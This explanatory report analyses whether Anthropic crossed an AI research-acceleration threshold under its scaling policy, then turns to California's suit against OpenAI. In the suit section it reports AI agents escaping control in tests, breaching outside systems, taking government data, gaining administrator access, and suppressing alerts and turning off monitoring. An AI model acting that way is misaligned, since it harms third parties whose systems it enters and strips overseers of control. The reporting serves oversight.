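#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

The threshold concerns the effect of AI, but other things can speed up research too. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that about 80% of the acceleration in October came from AI, and it thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025.

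If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast, which is below the threshold. For AI alone to double the pace, total progress would have to be about 2.25 times as fast (1 + 1 ÷ 0.8). METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes this figure, so the evidence does not settle whether the threshold was reached. A reviewer who counts all acceleration could say that Anthropic had reached it in October, while one who counts only AI's share could say that it was just short.

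The most dramatic number in the report comes from informal polls, in which Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Higher productivity doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because an engineer who can write an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait for the computers to run it, and many experiments find nothing useful. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave a best guess that making research labour four times as fast would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast. It also expressed doubt that Anthropic's models were producing a fourfold gain at the time.

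The reading of Cotra, the METR employee who thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold, is therefore reasonable, but other readings are possible. Hers is stronger if the threshold counts all acceleration, or if it is meant to give an early warning. Outsiders can't resolve the remaining questions because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood under the policy.

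#### What Anthropic did about it

Five days later, Anthropic declared in the prospectus that it had met the threshold. This settled the main question in Cotra's favour, but on different grounds. Anthropic based its decision on future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones, so the filing can't be used to date when the threshold was first crossed. METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. If they had, Anthropic's formal decision came almost four months late, and a reviewer would want to know which safeguards were in place during that time.

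On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had raised the standard it must meet before training. The delay might mean that the safeguards promised for this threshold were not ready, or that Anthropic had met the old standard and chosen a higher one, and a compliance review would need to distinguish between the two.

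Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. It makes the same complaint about a new rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. The rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. The public can't check any of this, but METR's embedded team could probably check the dates and some of the exempt projects. The commentary also admits that the prospectus had mentioned a delay of more than a month in October. It infers that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Securities law may for now be a better check on such claims than the policy.

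### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can also sue a developer under laws that contain no rules on AI evaluations. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. Reuters describes it as the first suit by a state over these cyberattacks.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims by California against OpenAI. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that unsafe testing created a *public nuisance*, which in California means harm to a whole community or a considerable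 number of people. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

Many of the allegations concern how OpenAI ran its evaluations. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office called the breach "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts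 and turn off monitoring.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem every major laboratory has identified. He said that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions.

This answer is stronger against some of the allegations than others. If every major developer has the same trouble, a court may find it harder to call OpenAI's practices unusually careless, though a whole industry can also be careless. The improvements since July affect whether a judge needs to order more. Neither point addresses the claim that OpenAI misled people before July. Deciding that would require comparing what OpenAI said about its tests with what its staff knew at the time. An auditor with dated logs and internal reports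 could do much of this work, as long as the auditor didn't let hindsight make the early warnings look clearer than they were.

#### What counts as one violation?

California wants the court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. The suit names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, and allows for others to be added. The total penalty could depend more on how the court counts violations than on the facts, a problem that also arises in scoring model reports. Bonta says that the breach was "only one of 80 known incidents". If the court counted each incident as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted each consumer who relied on a misleading statement, a million such consumers would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion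 for each defendant.

The number 80 comes from OpenAI itself, which reported over 80 cases to the state in which agents escaped its control during tests, according to IBTimes UK. The outlet adds that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. In AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta cites the figure to support his claim that OpenAI puts growth ahead of safety. The figure could also show that OpenAI looks for such incidents and records them, since a developer that kept no records would have had none to report.

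This is the legal risk Homewood and colleagues warned about. If full records mainly help the other side in court, companies have a reason to write less down and to give reviewers less. But the suit also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, and Reuters notes that AI companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. In September, OpenAI adopted a policy of leaning towards disclosure even when it is unsure whether an incident is significant. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations. If California wins, the judge could protect the incentive to keep records by being more lenient about incidents OpenAI reported promptly than about any it concealed.
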